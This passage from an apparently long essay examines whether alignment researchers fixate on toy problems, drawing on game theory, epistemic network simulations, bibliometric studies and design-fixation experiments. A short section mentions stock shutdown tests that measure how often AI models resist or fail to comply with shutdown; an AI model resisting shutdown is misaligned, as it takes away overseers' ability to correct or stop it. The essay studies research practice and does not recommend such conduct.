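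A late discovery is weak evidence of fixation, however, because a result can be hard to find even when people search widely. Researchers had also looked beyond tit for tat. Critics had pointed out that it does poorly when players make mistakes, and others had proposed more forgiving strategies and ones that repeat a move only if it worked well. In *A bibliometric study of research topics, collaboration and centrality in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2019), Glynatsi and Knight sorted 2,422 articles published between 1951 and 2018 into five topics, including experiments on people, biology and cooperation in networks. The number of publications was still growing in all five, and research on strategies made up less than a quarter of the articles.

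The same discovery is also good evidence that an old toy problem can keep producing new ideas. The game's fixed payoffs and two moves made an exact proof possible, and other researchers could check and challenge it immediately. By August 2012, *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything* had argued that evolving opponents would soon remove the new strategies' advantage. The mathematician Mike Shulman (2012), in *Zero-Determinant Strategies in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, admired the original paper but objected to the hype and misinterpretation around it. Some zero-determinant strategies also turned out to be generous. When Knight and colleagues added strategies from a later contest to Axelrod's second tournament, one of these came first and tit for tat came fourth.

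Press and Dyson dropped an assumption about strategies but kept the game's two players, two moves and fixed payoffs. Their work therefore cannot show whether researchers were studying the right game.

### The case for the stag hunt

The philosopher Brian Skyrms thought the stag hunt deserved more of the attention given to the Prisoner's Dilemma. *The Stag Hunt* (2001) takes up Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a deer only together but can each catch a hare alone. In Skyrms's version, a hare is worth 3 and a share of the deer is worth 4, but someone who hunts deer alone gets nothing.

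| | Y hunts deer | Y hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| X hunts deer | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| X hunts hare | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

In the stag hunt, nobody gains by abandoning a partner who cooperates. But the players need to trust each other, because hunting deer is the better choice only if the other player is more than 75% likely to do the same. Reassuring the players about each other can therefore solve the problem, whereas in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma it changes nothing, because each player still does better by defecting.

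Small details can determine which game is the right model. In *Evolution and the Social Contract*, Skyrms (2009) imagines two men in a rowing boat. If they sit side by side with one oar each, neither can get anywhere alone, and they face a stag hunt. If each has a pair of oars and badly wants to get home to a hot dinner, each will row whatever the other does. Without the dinner, each may prefer to let the other do the work, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

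Repetition can also turn a Prisoner's Dilemma into a stag hunt. Skyrms starts with a Prisoner's Dilemma in which mutual cooperation gives each player 3, mutual defection gives each 2, and a lone defector gets 4 while the other player gets 1. If there is always a 60% chance of another round, a game lasts 2.5 rounds on average. Suppose players either always defect or cooperate until the other defects. Two cooperators then get 7.5 each, and one who switched to constant defection would get only 7. Two defectors get 5 each, and one who switched to conditional cooperation would get 4. Each player now does best by matching the other, as in the stag hunt, so cooperation depends on whether the players trust each other to cooperate.

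The change of game led Skyrms to ask instead how a group that hunts hare could ever start to hunt deer. Standard models of evolution were discouraging, because a lone deer hunter always does worse. Skyrms and Robin Pemantle then let the players learn whom to meet, whereas most game theory had assumed a fixed pattern of meetings. Deer hunters came to meet one another, and if they did so quickly enough, the others began to copy them.

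Skyrms's claim of neglect is about social philosophy and is based on his knowledge of the field rather than a count of papers. He names four philosophers as exceptions and cites economists who had studied the stag hunt in detail. Still, the example shows that researchers can miss a question while producing many good answers to a related one. Even a clever new strategy for the Prisoner's Dilemma would not have helped anyone recognise that a situation was really a stag hunt.

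### A score, a contest and ease of teaching

Chess and the Prisoner's Dilemma both had a numerical score, public contests and rules that newcomers could learn quickly. The toy problems in alignment research have some of these features.

| Problem | Score | Contest | Ease of teaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Player ratings | Regular tournaments and large prizes | Familiar rules |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Average payoff | Axelrod's tournaments and later ones | A short story and four outcomes |
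| Off-switch game | None in common use | None | One person, one robot and one decision |
| Shutdown problem | Only for some proposed solutions | None | A simple button, but difficult theorems |
| Diamond vault | None; judges look for a counterexample | One, in 2022 | A memorable story, but technical proposals |
| Stock shutdown tests | Rate of resistance or non-compliance | None | A short scenario that a student can try to replicate |

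The only feature these problems all share is that they are easy to teach. This includes the off-switch game, which its inventors compared to the Prisoner's Dilemma. A simple problem probably spreads more easily, but people may also adopt its framing before they have seen any alternatives.

Scores and contests are less common in alignment research, so the pressure that led chess programmers towards deep search is mostly absent from its formal problems. Nobody can climb a ranking by making small improvements to an off-switch model. The vault contest offered money for proposals that survived the published counterexamples, rather than for beating a rival. The coin-collecting mazes used to test neutral agents do have scores, and the dispute over their usefulness measure resembles McCarthy's complaint, because an agent can score perfectly while collecting fewer coins.

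The stock shutdown tests most resemble chess. They produce a percentage that people outside the field can understand, and developers can train their models to lower it. A developer could reach a very low rate of resistance without learning why models resist, just as programmers built a chess champion without learning how people think. ShutdownMod makes this harder by also measuring whether models obey fake requests.

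## Idea diversity in research communities

A research field can stay varied even if all its members are fixated, as long as they are fixated on different things. It can also narrow when none of them is biased, because researchers learn from one another's results and tend to drop approaches that seem to be failing. Philosophers of science have simulated both possibilities, and other researchers have looked for signs of narrowing in publication records.

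### When sharing results misleads everyone

In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), the philosopher Kevin Zollman imagines four medical researchers, A to D, comparing a new treatment with an established one. Each tests whichever treatment they think is better, so C and D test the new one. The new treatment is better, but both happen to get discouraging results. Such a result has a 40% chance of occurring if the new treatment is better and a 60% chance if it is worse. The table shows the probability each researcher assigns to the new treatment being better.

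| Researcher | At the start | After seeing both results | After seeing only their own results |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.33 | 0.18 | 0.33 |
| B | 0.49 | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| C | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.41 |
| D | 0.66 | 0.46 | 0.56 |

If the researchers share their results, all four end up preferring the old treatment. They learn nothing about the new one from further work on the old one, so they never discover their mistake. The chance of this much bad luck is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%. If they had kept their results to themselves, D would have kept testing the new treatment, and one favourable result would have brought D's estimate back to 0.66.

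Zollman then simulated groups of up to about ten researchers, using a model by the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal. In each round, researchers use the method that looks better to them, then learn from their own results and those of the people they are connected to. In some groups everyone sees all the results, while in others the researchers form a ring and see only two neighbours' results besides their own. Over 10,000 runs for each group size, the ring was more likely to end up with the better method but took much longer. Zollman also tested every possible network of three to six researchers, and those with fewer links tended to be more reliable but slower.

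When the better method gives disappointing results by chance, those results spread through the links between people. After such results, about four times as many people switched methods in a fully connected group of six as in the most reliable network of that size. Good results also spread faster in the fully connected group, which explains its speed.

The researchers in this model are not fixated, since they know about both methods and respond sensibly to the evidence they have. They could explain why they gave up the better method by citing genuine results that happened to be misleading. A field that can give reasons for rejecting an alternative may therefore still be wrong about it, especially if everyone relied on the same few results. This may have happened in computer chess, because further wins for deep search were little evidence of what the abandoned selective programs could have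 become.

### How often the effect occurs

Zollman's simulations used an old method that succeeded 50% of the time and a new one that succeeded 50.1% of the time. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) reran the model with a wider range of settings and found that the advantage of sparse communication usually disappears.

With ten researchers who each made 1,000 trials per round, the ring's advantage fell below two percentage points when the new method succeeded 51% of the time. At 52.5% and above, the advantage was undetectable. It also shrank in larger groups. With 100 researchers and Zollman's original success rates, the fully connected group found the better method in 99.12% of runs, after an average of 20 rounds. The ring found it every time, but needed an average of 1,977 rounds. Smaller batches of trials increased the ring's advantage.

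Sparse communication helps only when a small group has little data and the options are hard to tell apart. Even then, Rosenstock and colleagues think there are better remedies than withholding good data from people who have very little. Stubborn or exploratory researchers can keep working on a method that looks less promising, or the field can demand more evidence before it abandons a method. Rosenstock and colleagues also point out that every model they discuss supports Zollman's finding that a community needs to keep some diversity of belief for a while.

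Work on alignment theory arguably meets these conditions, since few people do it and they rarely get decisive data. The diamond vault contest, for example, resembled a fully connected group. Every entrant saw the same counterexamples, so if the Alignment Research Center's shaky argument against consistency checks was wrong, it discouraged all of them from pursuing the idea at once. However, anyone can check the reasoning behind a counterexample, unlike the result of a noisy experiment, so one careful reader can revive an idea that the whole field has dropped.

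### Followers and mavericks

In Zollman's model, researchers choose between two methods. *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor* (Weisberg and Muldoon, 2009) instead represents research approaches as locations on a landscape. The height of each location represents how significant the results of that approach would be. The scientists search for high ground without knowing the landscape in advance.

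Weisberg and Muldoon compared three ways of searching. Some scientists ignore what others have found. Followers prefer approaches that others have tried, while mavericks avoid them. A community of only followers did worse than one whose members ignored each other, and a community of only mavericks did far better than either. In mixed communities, mavericks also made the followers more productive. Weisberg and Muldoon concluded that a mixture would be ideal in many areas of research.

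Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson soon challenged these results in *Epistemic Landscapes, Optimal Search, and the Division of Cognitive Labor* (2015). They argue that deliberately seeking novelty is not necessarily the best strategy, and they identify errors behind the conclusion that a community benefits from dividing its work in this way. Using a more general landscape, they also find reason to doubt that learning from others helps much in complex environments. This counts against followers as well, so the paper does not defend crowding around a familiar approach.

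Thoma (2015), in *The epistemic division of labor revisited*, raised a different objection. The original model suggests that every scientist should be a maverick, a result Thoma attributes to implausible assumptions. In Thoma's own landscape model, dividing the work between explorers and followers does help, with one restriction. Three papers using similar models reached different conclusions about whether a field needs mavericks, followers or both.

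There is more agreement that diversity has drawbacks. Wu and O'Connor (2022) warn in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?* that whatever keeps a community diverse can also delay its agreement on a successful theory. In alignment research, a delay could be harmful if AI systems become dangerous before the field has settled on a method that works.

A landscape model can represent researchers who crowd around one solution to a toy problem. It is less able to represent fixation on a problem frame, because the frame determines which approaches the landscape includes. For example, if every model of shutdown has one human, the landscape omits approaches that deal with disagreement between people, so even a maverick who avoids every approach already tried could not find them.

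### Citations in large fields

Publication records supplement simulations with some evidence of what has happened in real research communities. In *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, Chu and Evans (2021) studied what happens to a field's best-known papers as the field publishes more each year. They analysed 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers from 1960 to 2014, in 241 subjects.

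In large fields, the best-known papers take a larger share of the attention. The figures for electrical and electronic engineering show the pattern.

| Papers published per year | Citations to the top 0.1% of papers | Citations to the top 1% | Citations to the bottom half |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 10,000 | 1.5% | 8.6% | 43.7% |
| 50,000 | 3.5% | 11.9% | Just over 20% |
| 100,000 | 5.7% | 16.7% | Just over 20% |

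The ranking of the most-cited papers also changes less from year to year in larger fields. Chu and Evans compared each field's 50 most-cited papers in one year with the same list a year later, using a correlation that is 1 when the order stays the same and near 0 when the two orders are unrelated. It was about 0.25 in fields that published 1,000 papers a year and 0.74 in those that published 100,000. New papers in large fields were also less likely to overturn earlier work. Chu and Evans counted a paper as disruptive if later papers tended to cite it without citing the work it built on. About 49% of papers were disruptive in fields with 1,000 papers a year, but only 13% in fields with 100,000.

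Chu and Evans suggest that new ideas arrive so quickly that they crowd each other out, and that overloaded readers make sense of a new paper by relating it to papers they already know. Authors therefore present their work in terms of famous papers to show readers where it belongs. A canonical toy problem could easily serve the same purpose. A researcher who mentions the off-switch game in an introduction shows readers in a few words what the paper is about, whether or not the game influenced the work.

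Fields usually age as they grow, so age might explain the pattern instead. In the paper's *Supplementary Information*, Chu and Evans found that size still mattered after they controlled for the year. Publishing ten times as many papers raised the correlation between one year's list and the next by 0.09, about as much as 15 years of ageing. They could not rule out that a field first finds a productive set of ideas and then grows because of it.

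The supplement also reports that in electrical engineering, how often authors cited the most famous papers depended more on the field's current size than on its size when they entered it. The effect of current size was 16 to 30 times larger. If researchers mainly repeated what they absorbed as students, the field's size at entry should have mattered more. Experienced researchers instead changed their habits as the field grew, which looks more like a response to overload or reviewers' expectations than a lasting effect of early examples. However, a field's size is only a crude stand-in for what students learned there.

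A field can keep making progress while its list of famous papers stays the same. Chu and Evans point out that the same article was the most cited in molecular biology every year from 1982. It describes a method for measuring small quantities of protein, and biologists have discovered a great deal while using it. A toy problem could likewise remain famous because researchers use it as a tool to study new questions.

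### More output and a narrower range

AI tools may be adding to the pressure towards popular topics. In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024) examined AI's use in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. The latest version of their study covers 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who did not, and received 4.84 times as many citations. The advantage remained when the researchers compared people with similar early careers to test whether successful scientists were simply quicker to adopt AI.

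Hao and colleagues measured the range of topics by using a language model to turn each paper into a point in a space where papers on similar subjects lie close together. They then measured how widely the points were spread within random batches of papers. The typical spread for papers that used AI was 4.63% smaller than for papers that did not. The difference appeared in all six disciplines and in more than 70% of their subfields.

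The 4.63% figure compares papers that used AI with papers that did not, and only 0.75% of the papers used AI, so it does not mean that science as a whole lost that share of its topics. Most of the evidence predates large language models, although Hao and colleagues report similar early results for the newest tools.

Hao and colleagues found that a topic's popularity, earlier impact and funding had almost nothing to do with how much researchers used AI to study it. The amount of available data mattered much more. Scientists chose topics where their tools worked, which does not require fixation. AI could similarly make toy problems more attractive than questions nobody has yet defined, because their exact definitions and checkable proofs suit AI systems that are good at mathematics. The study left out mathematics and computer science, so its data cannot show whether this is happening.

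A narrower range of topics does not make the individual papers less original. In *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?*, Ding, Lawson and Shapira (2026) scored more than a million papers for creativity, which they defined as a combination of novelty and later citations. Papers that used AI were 5.5 to 10.2 percentage points more likely to score in the top tenth. Those that applied existing AI tools did best at combining familiar ideas in unusual ways, while those that adapted AI to a particular problem were relatively better at introducing new concepts. Part of the score may reflect AI's popularity, since AI papers attract citations anyway. Both studies could be right, because many papers can each be original and still concentrate in the same area. The experiments on worked examples pointed to the same possibility.

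Concerns about the diversity of AI research predate the widespread use of language models. In *A narrowing of AI research?* (2020), Joel Klinger, Juan Mateos-Garcia and Konstantinos Stathoulopoulos reported that the range of topics in AI preprints had stopped growing in recent years. Papers with authors from companies covered a narrower range than academic papers and had more influence. Company researchers concentrated on deep learning, which needs large amounts of data and computing power. Incentives are an obvious explanation, since companies could afford both, but deep learning was also producing better results than other methods.

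### What safety researchers publish

In *Whose Safety?* (2026), the most detailed recent count of AI safety research, Mírian Silva and Serena Oduro analysed 69,290 papers from the main programmes of ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. A language model identified 2,182 of them as safety papers from their titles and abstracts, then assigned each a main subdomain from a list of 19.

| Subdomain | Papers | Share |
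|---|---|---|
| Interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) | 761 | 34.9% |
| Red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) | 422 | 19.3% |
| Alignment training (training a model to behave as intended) | 398 | 18.2% |
| Adversarial robustness | 127 | 5.8% |
| Safeguards | 124 | 5.7% |
| Scalable oversight (supervising systems that are hard for people to check) | 113 | 5.2% |
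| Evaluations of harm and trustworthiness | 91 | 4.2% |
| Agent foundations (the mathematical theory of agents) | 37 | 1.7% |
| Eleven others combined | 109 | 5.0% |

The first three subdomains account for 72% of the papers. Scheming and deception, dangerous capabilities, AI control and biological risk together make up only 28 papers (1.3%), although fears about such dangers are a large part of the public case for safety research.

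Agent foundations, the subdomain where the off-switch game and the shutdown problem fit best, had about six papers in 2020 and about eight in 2025. Its share of safety papers fell from 17.6% to 0.6% over that period because the total grew from 34 to 1,282. If researchers are fixated on formal toy problems, the fixation has not produced many papers about them at the large conferences.

The growth itself may matter more in future. By Chu and Evans's figures, a field that publishes about 1,000 papers a year still has a fairly fluid list of leading papers, and safety research was about that size at these conferences in 2025. But the same ten conferences accepted 20,160 papers in total that year, and safety researchers compete with the rest of this larger field for the attention of readers and reviewers.

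### Definitions and venues

The 72% figure depends on how finely Silva and Oduro divided the field. They counted interpretability as one subdomain, with 761 papers, and AI control as another, with two. Splitting interpretability into several methods would make the field look more varied without adding any papers. Sorting the entries in the diamond vault contest raised the same difficulty.

The definition of safety also matters. Silva and Oduro chose a narrow one that centres on highly capable AI and catastrophic risk, because AI companies use it in their own safety policies. They put most work on the reliability of ordinary systems in a separate class. Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller had used a broader definition in an earlier study of many of the same conferences. Of the 1,882 papers matched across the two studies that Roytburg and Miller had called safety, Silva and Oduro's first round of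 sorting put only 27% in the safety class and about 63% in reliability or general machine learning. The two pairs of researchers agreed on about 81% of ethics papers. People discussing how varied "AI safety" is may therefore be referring to largely different sets of papers.

Conferences are a selective source too. Silva and Oduro left out workshops, journals, preprints and company reports, so their count could not include the original report on the diamond vault, the contest that followed it or any of the forum posts about toy problems. Of the safety papers they counted, 94% relied on automated measurements and about 1% studied people. Large machine learning conferences favour work that produces numbers, so the count may reflect what these conferences accept as much as what safety researchers think about. This would fit John Wentworth's argument about incentives.

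An older study, *Researching Alignment Research* (2022) by Jan Kirchner and colleagues, covered alignment papers and also posts from online forums, which conferences miss. An algorithm grouped these documents by their text into five clusters, which the researchers labelled agent alignment, alignment foundations, tool alignment, AI governance and value alignment. Foundational theory formed its own cluster, whereas it barely appears in the conference count. The difference may come from the date, the sources or the method, since an algorithm that sorts texts into five groups will find five groups in almost any collection.

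Silva and Oduro mainly asked whether safety research addresses harm to Black people. Eight of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race, and none named Black communities. Only 11% of safety papers mentioned any harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of ethics papers. This is partly because the classification put most work on social bias under ethics, so the researchers also checked the wording of all 254 papers that focused on race, whichever class they were in. Only three described racial harm as a safety problem. Some of the others found that safety measures, such as filters for toxic language, worked badly for speakers of African American English.

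The finding is also relevant to how shutdown problems are set up. The off-switch game has one human, and Elliott Thornley assumes in his work on the shutdown problem that everyone wants the same things. Both leave out the question of whose interests an AI system serves, which ethics researchers study in detail. Safety researchers who rarely read that work would have fewer chances to notice the omission.

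### Who works with whom

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how separate AI safety and AI ethics researchers are by examining co-authorship in 6,442 safety or ethics papers from twelve conferences. They found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within safety or within ethics. If the network's 1,233 pure safety authors and 1,003 pure ethics authors had chosen co-authors at random, the figure would have been about 50%.

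The labels make this divide hard to interpret. Roytburg and Miller scored each paper by counting safety and ethics keywords, and gave each author a score based on all their papers. An author with even one keyword from the other side counted as mixed. Of the 4,564 authors who had written at least two papers, 51% fell into this mixed group, so treating them differently could change the result considerably. Joint papers also show only one kind of contact, since people may read each other's work without writing together.

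Roytburg and Miller also stress how few people connect the two fields. The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest co-author chains between safety and ethics. But the figure was still 52.9% when the researchers shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, so most of this dependence on a few people comes from the general shape of the network rather than the divide. The separation is clearer in chains of up to five co-authors, which connected 16.9% of pairs with one safety and one ethics author, compared with 21.5% when the labels were random.

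According to Silva and Oduro, *Building the Epistemic Community of AI Safety* (Ahmed and colleagues, 2023) describes AI safety researchers as a close-knit community that grew up mainly outside universities. Its members share a concern with catastrophic risk, a vocabulary, a set of methods and overlapping sources of funding. A newcomer to such a community could easily keep encountering the same few examples. This closeness would also help members understand each other's proposals and find flaws in them.

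Zollman's model suggests that some separation between research groups can help, because one group's mistakes do not immediately spread to the other. This works only if both groups are studying the same question. Safety and ethics researchers mostly ask different questions, so keeping them apart preserves different ways of framing problems but gives neither group a second opinion on its own questions. Roytburg and Miller want the two fields to share tests, such as one that requires a model to treat groups of people fairly while resisting attempts to get around its safeguards. Such a test would bring a neglected difficulty into safety research, but if everyone adopted it, it would also become another stock problem with its own assumptions.

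### Topics, papers and toy problems

None of these studies measured how much researchers rely on toy problems. Counting papers by topic can hide both differences within a topic and similarities across topics. Silva and Oduro's scheme would probably place most proposals for the shutdown problem in agent foundations, where they would look like one small topic despite their differences. Papers on red-teaming, safeguards and alignment training would count as three topics even if they all assumed one model and one user.

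A better measure would track a toy problem's assumptions through later work. Researchers could take papers that cite the off-switch game and record whether each one keeps the single human and the single kind of "off", whether it gives a reason for doing so, and whether these assumptions suit the system it discusses. They could do the same for papers on similar questions that do not cite the game. If the arbitrary assumptions were equally common in both sets, the game would probably not be their source. If they were much more common in papers that cite the game, fixation would become more plausible, although authors may also cite it because they already share its assumptions.

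## Techniques for reducing fixation

Defixation is any technique meant to reduce fixation. Psychologists and design researchers have tried warning people about fixation, showing them that they have fixated, giving them a break, and describing the problem in new terms. A 2023 systematic review of 53 experimental studies argues that what works depends partly on the source of the fixation. People can fixate on information they have just received, such as an example, or on knowledge they have had for years that the problem brings to mind. A toy problem could cause both kinds of fixation, because a newcomer first meets it as an example and later knows it by heart.

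### Warnings

A warning should work if people copy an example because they haven't noticed its influence, or because they think they are supposed to. *Enhancing creativity by demonstrating individual vulnerability to fixation* (Neroni and Crilly, 2020) lists several cases where warnings worked. Luchins told some of his groups "don't be blind", which reduced the effect of the learned method by about 55%. In a 2005 experiment with flawed designs, Chrysikou and Weisberg eliminated the example's effect by telling people to avoid its flaws. Pointing out the flaws without that instruction was not enough.

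Smith, Ward and Schumacher (1993), in *Constraining effects of examples in a creative generation task*, did not succeed in reducing fixation. They gave psychology students 20 minutes to invent creatures for a planet like Earth. Three groups first looked for 90 seconds at three example creatures, each with four legs, two antennae and a tail. For each student, the researchers calculated the share of creatures that had each feature and averaged the three shares.

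| Group (20 students each) | Average share of creatures with the examples' features |
|---|---|
| No examples | 16% |
| Examples, no further instruction | 25% |
| Examples, told that examples restrict creativity and to be as different as possible | 33% |
| Examples, told to produce similar ideas | 44% |

The difference between 25% and 33% could easily be due to chance, so the warning probably did no harm, but there is no sign that it helped. The last group shows that students could copy more when they tried. Smith and colleagues concluded that the uninstructed students had not been copying on purpose.

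Perttula and Sipilä also found fixation in 2007 after clearly telling people not to reproduce the examples, and Jansson and Smith's instructions had failed in the same way. Nobody has fully explained the conflicting results. Chrysikou and Weisberg pointed out that their participants worked alone, whereas Jansson and Smith ran their sessions in groups. Chrysikou and Weisberg also tested psychology students, while the failures mostly involved engineers, so the 2023 review suggests that a warning can counteract an example but not an example combined with professional knowledge. Smith and colleagues also tested psychology students, which counts against this explanation, although those students may have been influenced by their everyday knowledge of animals with four legs and a tail.

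The wording of a warning may matter too. In a 2020 experiment by Ezzat and colleagues, people who were told not to copy a specific example produced more fixated and less original ideas. A warning that described the example only by its general category had the opposite effect. For the off-switch game, "do not rely on the system's own decision" would rule out a category of proposals without describing any of them, whereas "do not propose another robot that waits for permission" would keep people thinking about the robot.

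Howard, Maier and colleagues (2013), in *Overcoming design fixation through education and creativity methods*, tested a longer kind of warning, a 25-minute lecture on fixation. They asked 12 teams of four master's students to work on the three briefs from Jansson and Smith's study, each with its flawed example. Every team did one brief before it had heard of fixation, another after the lecture, and the last after also learning the Bad Ideas method, in which people invent deliberately bad ideas, work out what is wrong with them and turn them into good ones. Different teams did the briefs in different orders. The table gives the average number of copied flaws per design.

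| Brief | Before the lecture | After the lecture | After Bad Ideas training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring cup | 1.11 | 0.79 | 1.10 |
| Coffee cup | 0.46 | 0.32 | 0.55 |
| Bicycle rack | 1.00 | 0.46 | 0.58 |
| All three | 0.88 | 0.54 | 0.70 |

The lecture seems to have helped with every brief. The Bad Ideas method seems to have undone some of the benefit, perhaps because it took up time or the students were tired by then. But the teams counted the flaws in their own work, after the researchers had told them what to look for. Every team also heard the lecture between its first and second briefs, so practice could explain part of the improvement.

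A more basic problem is that the paper gives two different orders for the briefs. The results above follow the order in its appendix, but its schedule for the day swaps the briefs that each team did in the first and second sessions. If the schedule were correct, the number of flaws would have risen from 0.54 to 0.88 after the lecture. The schedule is probably wrong, because the paper's discussion of the bicycle rack agrees with the appendix, but the experiment is still weak evidence that lectures reduce fixation.

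### Showing people their own fixation

People often accept that others have a bias but doubt that they have it themselves. Neroni and Crilly therefore compared telling people about fixation with letting them experience it. They recruited 168 students online and analysed results from the 109 who completed the tasks properly.

One group did six jar problems like Luchins's, with a shortcut only in the last. Nearly everyone missed it. The researchers then showed each person their own answer and explained why most people miss the shortcut. A second group read about fixation and about typical results on the jar problems, and had to answer five questions on the text correctly before moving on. A control group did arithmetic with the jars and learned nothing about fixation.

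All three groups then looked for paths through grids of letters. The first six grids each had only one solution, a path of ten letters. The seventh also had a path of six letters, and the instructions were to find the shortest path.

| Group | People | Used the long path on the seventh grid |
|---|---|---|
| Experienced their own fixation | 36 | 72% |
| Read about fixation | 35 | 94% |
| Control | 38 | 92% |

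Reading about fixation made no detectable difference, even though everyone in that group had passed the test. Experiencing fixation helped, but nearly three-quarters of the people who had just seen themselves miss a shortcut then missed another one.

On a final grid, only the short path worked. About 71% of participants failed to solve it, and failure rates did not differ significantly among the three groups. Among those who solved it, participants who had experienced their own fixation took little more than a third as long as those in the other groups.

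In both tasks, several problems that share one solution lead up to a problem with a shortcut. People in the first group may have learned to expect a shortcut in this kind of test rather than to resist fixation in general. A researcher who missed the shortcut in a puzzle might be no better afterward at noticing an assumption in a model of shutdown. A more relevant demonstration would use the researcher's own work, for example by showing them that all their proposals for the off-switch game assume a single human.

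This result may also explain why Howard and colleagues' lecture was more successful than Neroni and Crilly's text. The lecture ended with three problems that the students tried to solve before hearing the answers, so some of them probably experienced fixation for themselves.

Feedback from the task itself can also reduce fixation. In a 2014 study by Viswanathan and colleagues, warnings did not stop designers from copying an example's bad features, but building and testing physical models of their ideas made the faults obvious and reduced the copying. A counterexample could similarly expose a fault in a formal proposal, but only if the fault shows up within the toy problem. For example, testing inside the off-switch game would not reveal a fault that appears only when two people disagree.

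### Breaks

Many people find that a solution comes to them after they stop working on a problem. To study this, psychologists often use puzzles that ask for one word that goes with each of three others. For "apple", "house" and "family", the answer is "tree". Smith and colleagues describe how people do worse on this puzzle if they have recently studied the pairs "apple pie", "house-warming" and "family secret", because the wrong words keep coming to mind.

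In 2009, Kohn and Smith gave people a break from puzzles they had failed to solve after seeing misleading words. The break helped only when the puzzle was out of sight. The misleading words probably fade from memory unless people keep looking at the puzzle. If breaks helped by giving people more time to think, leaving the puzzle in view should have helped at least as much. An earlier experiment by Smith and Blankenship also supports the forgetting explanation, since a break helped people solve more puzzles and made them worse at recalling the misleading clues.

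Forgetting cannot be the only cause, because longer breaks should then work better, and experiments have not shown this consistently. In a 2004 study by Segal, breaks helped people with a puzzle that their knowledge of shapes had led them to misunderstand, but the length of the break made no difference. Segal suggested that a break simply draws attention away from the failed approach, so that people return with different assumptions.

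A break may do little to reduce fixation in experts. In 1998, Wiley used word puzzles designed to mislead people who knew a lot about a particular subject. Breaks helped people with little knowledge of the subject who had seen misleading clues, but not people misled by their own expertise. Telling the experts not to use their knowledge did not help either. Researchers who have worked with the off-switch game for years are in much the same position, because a week away may clear a recent paper from their minds but will not make them forget the game.

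The evidence that a delay reduces fixation in open-ended tasks is mixed. In their second experiment, Smith and colleagues showed students examples, then had them spend 23 minutes on another creative task before drawing creatures. The share of the examples' features in the drawings was 26%, compared with 42% when students started drawing at once. But among students who had seen no examples, the share also fell, from 19% to 10%, when drawing creatures was their second task instead of their first. The researchers therefore attributed the fall to the order of the tasks rather than the delay.

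A two-day break had more effect in a 2014 study by Tsenn and colleagues. On the second day, designers copied fewer features from the example and produced a wider variety of ideas, but they repeated many of their own ideas from the first day. This pattern would fit Wiley's finding if people's own ideas are harder to set aside than someone else's.

People are also poor judges of when they need a break. In 2017 experiments by Lu and colleagues, people who switched between two tasks at set times, before they got stuck, solved more problems and had more varied and novel ideas. A research group could easily copy this by having its members alternate between two unrelated problems on a fixed timetable.

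### Analogies and restated functions

Researchers can point people to other sources of ideas instead of telling them what to avoid. They can describe what a design must do without saying how, or offer analogies, things that do a similar job in a different setting.

Linsey, Tseng and colleagues tested a combination of these methods at a 2008 workshop, described in *A Study of Design Fixation, Its Mitigation and Perception in Engineering Design* (2010). The participants were mostly university staff who taught or studied engineering design, so they should have been harder to fixate than most people. They had 45 minutes to think of ways to shell peanuts quickly and without electricity in places such as Haiti and West Africa.

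The control group of nine people received only the problem. The fixation group of 12 also saw an example, a petrol-powered press that crushed the shells but left them mixed with the nuts. The press was complicated, expensive and likely to damage the peanuts, flaws that a trained engineer should have noticed. The defixation group of 10 saw the same press, along with a short description of the functions the machine had to perform, some useful analogies, a list of energy sources and a rough calculation.

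| Measure | Control group compared with fixation group | Defixation group compared with fixation group |
|---|---|---|
| Number of different ideas | More (p < 0.02) | More, but not significantly |
| Share of the press's features used | Smaller (p = 0.02) | Smaller (p = 0.08) |
| Share of designs with a petrol engine | Smaller | Smaller (p < 0.08) |
| Number of energy sources | No significant difference | More (p = 0.09) |

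The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the groups did not really differ, and researchers usually require it to be below 0.05. By that standard, the example clearly caused fixation, even in people who taught design. The evidence that the extra materials reduced it is only suggestive, because none of the direct comparisons between the fixation and defixation groups reached the threshold. Linsey and colleagues conclude more firmly that the materials as a whole worked. All the differences point in the same direction, and a study with groups of 10 and 12 could easily miss a real effect.

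Some of the improvement may come from copying rather than a wider search. People given a list of energy sources can use more energy sources by copying from it, and many of the defixation group's analogies came directly from the materials. The experiment also cannot show which materials helped. The defixation group used slightly more analogies than the others, but this difference was not significant either.

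The participants were poor judges of how the materials had affected them. The fixation group tended to think the press had helped, although it produced fewer ideas than people who never saw the press. The defixation group was unsure whether the press had helped and agreed only mildly that the extra materials had. Asking alignment researchers whether a toy problem has helped their thinking would therefore reveal little about its effect.

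In 2012, McCaffrey tested restatement more directly by teaching people to break an object into parts and describe each part without mentioning its use. Duncker's box of tacks, for example, becomes a flat piece of card with four low sides, which is easier to imagine as a shelf. People who learned this technique solved more puzzles that required an unusual use of a familiar object.

In a 2016 study, Atilola and colleagues presented an example design as a branching diagram that described its functions in words. Designers who saw this diagram copied fewer features than those who saw a sketch, and produced better ideas. The benefit disappeared when designers saw the diagram and the sketch together. Restating a toy problem may similarly do little to reduce fixation if the familiar version appears beside it.

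### When less fixation means better results

The 2023 review found that when a problem has a right answer, reducing fixation helps more people find it. It also found that on open-ended problems, reducing fixation does not reliably lead to better ideas, because an unfamiliar idea can easily be worse than a familiar one. Ideas can also improve while people remain fixated. In several experiments, showing designers a more detailed picture of an example did not reduce copying, but it made their designs more practical.

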